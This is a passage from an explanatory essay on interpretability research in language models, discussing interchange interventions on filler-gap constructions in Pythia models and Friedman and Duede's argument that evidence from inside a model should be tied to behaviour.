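- "I wonder if the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him".

They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in the hidden state of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Copying the value along this direction from the first opening into the second should make the model expect a full stop instead of "him". They then learned directions from six constructions and tested them on a seventh, so the search could not fit the directions to the test construction.

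The researchers used two controls to check for simpler explanations. One was subject-verb agreement, which also connects distant words but has no gap. The other compared verbs such as "ran", which need no object, with verbs such as "liked", which do. It required the same choice between a full stop and "him", again without a gap. In single-clause sentences, the directions had significantly more effect on the held-out constructions than on either control, wherever in the sentence the researchers intervened. Results for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were similar.

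Linguistic theory had already grouped the constructions here, so the researchers could not simply pick whichever cases fitted their direction. The results also suggest that one causal factor contributes to several abilities, as Evans's account requires. But the shared factor is not quite what linguists might expect. Transfer was generally stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, although whether a filler is a person or a thing should not affect the structure. Transfer also didn't seem to extend between one-clause and two-clause sentences, although a filler can belong to a gap in a more distant clause.

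The experiment also does not show whether the model has a variable for the gap's value. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which applies the same method to small language models, defines its variable as 1 if a filler is present and 0 otherwise. Changing that variable makes the model predict a gap but does not determine what fills it. To test for a variable that holds the filler, a researcher could replace "the gazelle" with "the zebra" in the relevant part of the hidden state and then ask the model what the lion ate. Even a clear success would be evidence only about the model, and linguists would still have to test on people any hypothesis it suggested about English speakers.

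### Evidence from behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that evidence from inside a model is too fragile unless researchers tie it to behaviour across many contexts. They mainly target claims that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. For instance, a probe that separates true statements from false ones may suggest that the model represents truth, but it might instead be detecting what experts widely believe, since the two nearly always go together in the test data. In one case Friedman and Duede discuss, a probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

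Even a reliable signal for truth would not show that the model believes anything. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. To distinguish acceptance from belief, we change what is at stake or offer new evidence, and see whether the person still relies on the claim. Friedman and Duede want similar tests for language models that vary the prompts, the earlier conversation and the tools available to the model.

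They draw a parallel with a 2017 argument about neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish produce electric fields to locate objects, and change their signals when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had mapped this response using signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, whereas signals from prey cover only a small part of the body. When they applied these smaller signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

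The argument applies strongly to probes, which do not test whether the rest of the network uses what they detect. It is weaker against interchange interventions, because these measure what the network does after a change. A count is also easier to define than a belief, and the hypothesised program predicts an exact output for each transplant. But researchers often test those predictions on one narrow task, and testing a wider range of behaviour might show that the supposed count is something else. The transplants between sums and questions about months are closer to what Friedman and Duede recommend. Friedman and Duede do not reject research on the insides of models, but they doubt that it provides even the largest part of the explanation.

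Williams and colleagues think it is misleading to set the study of mechanisms against the study of behaviour. They recommend looking at edge cases and patterns of failure that might be characteristic of a particular algorithm. In the counting networks, for example, transplants fail more often at larger counts.

Ordinary behaviour alone can leave open whether a system contains a variable, as it did for the Up-Down and Up-Up programs until researchers tried transplants. Linguists who disagree about whether "It is raining" contains a variable mostly agree about what the sentence means in each context, but they have no test like the transplants.
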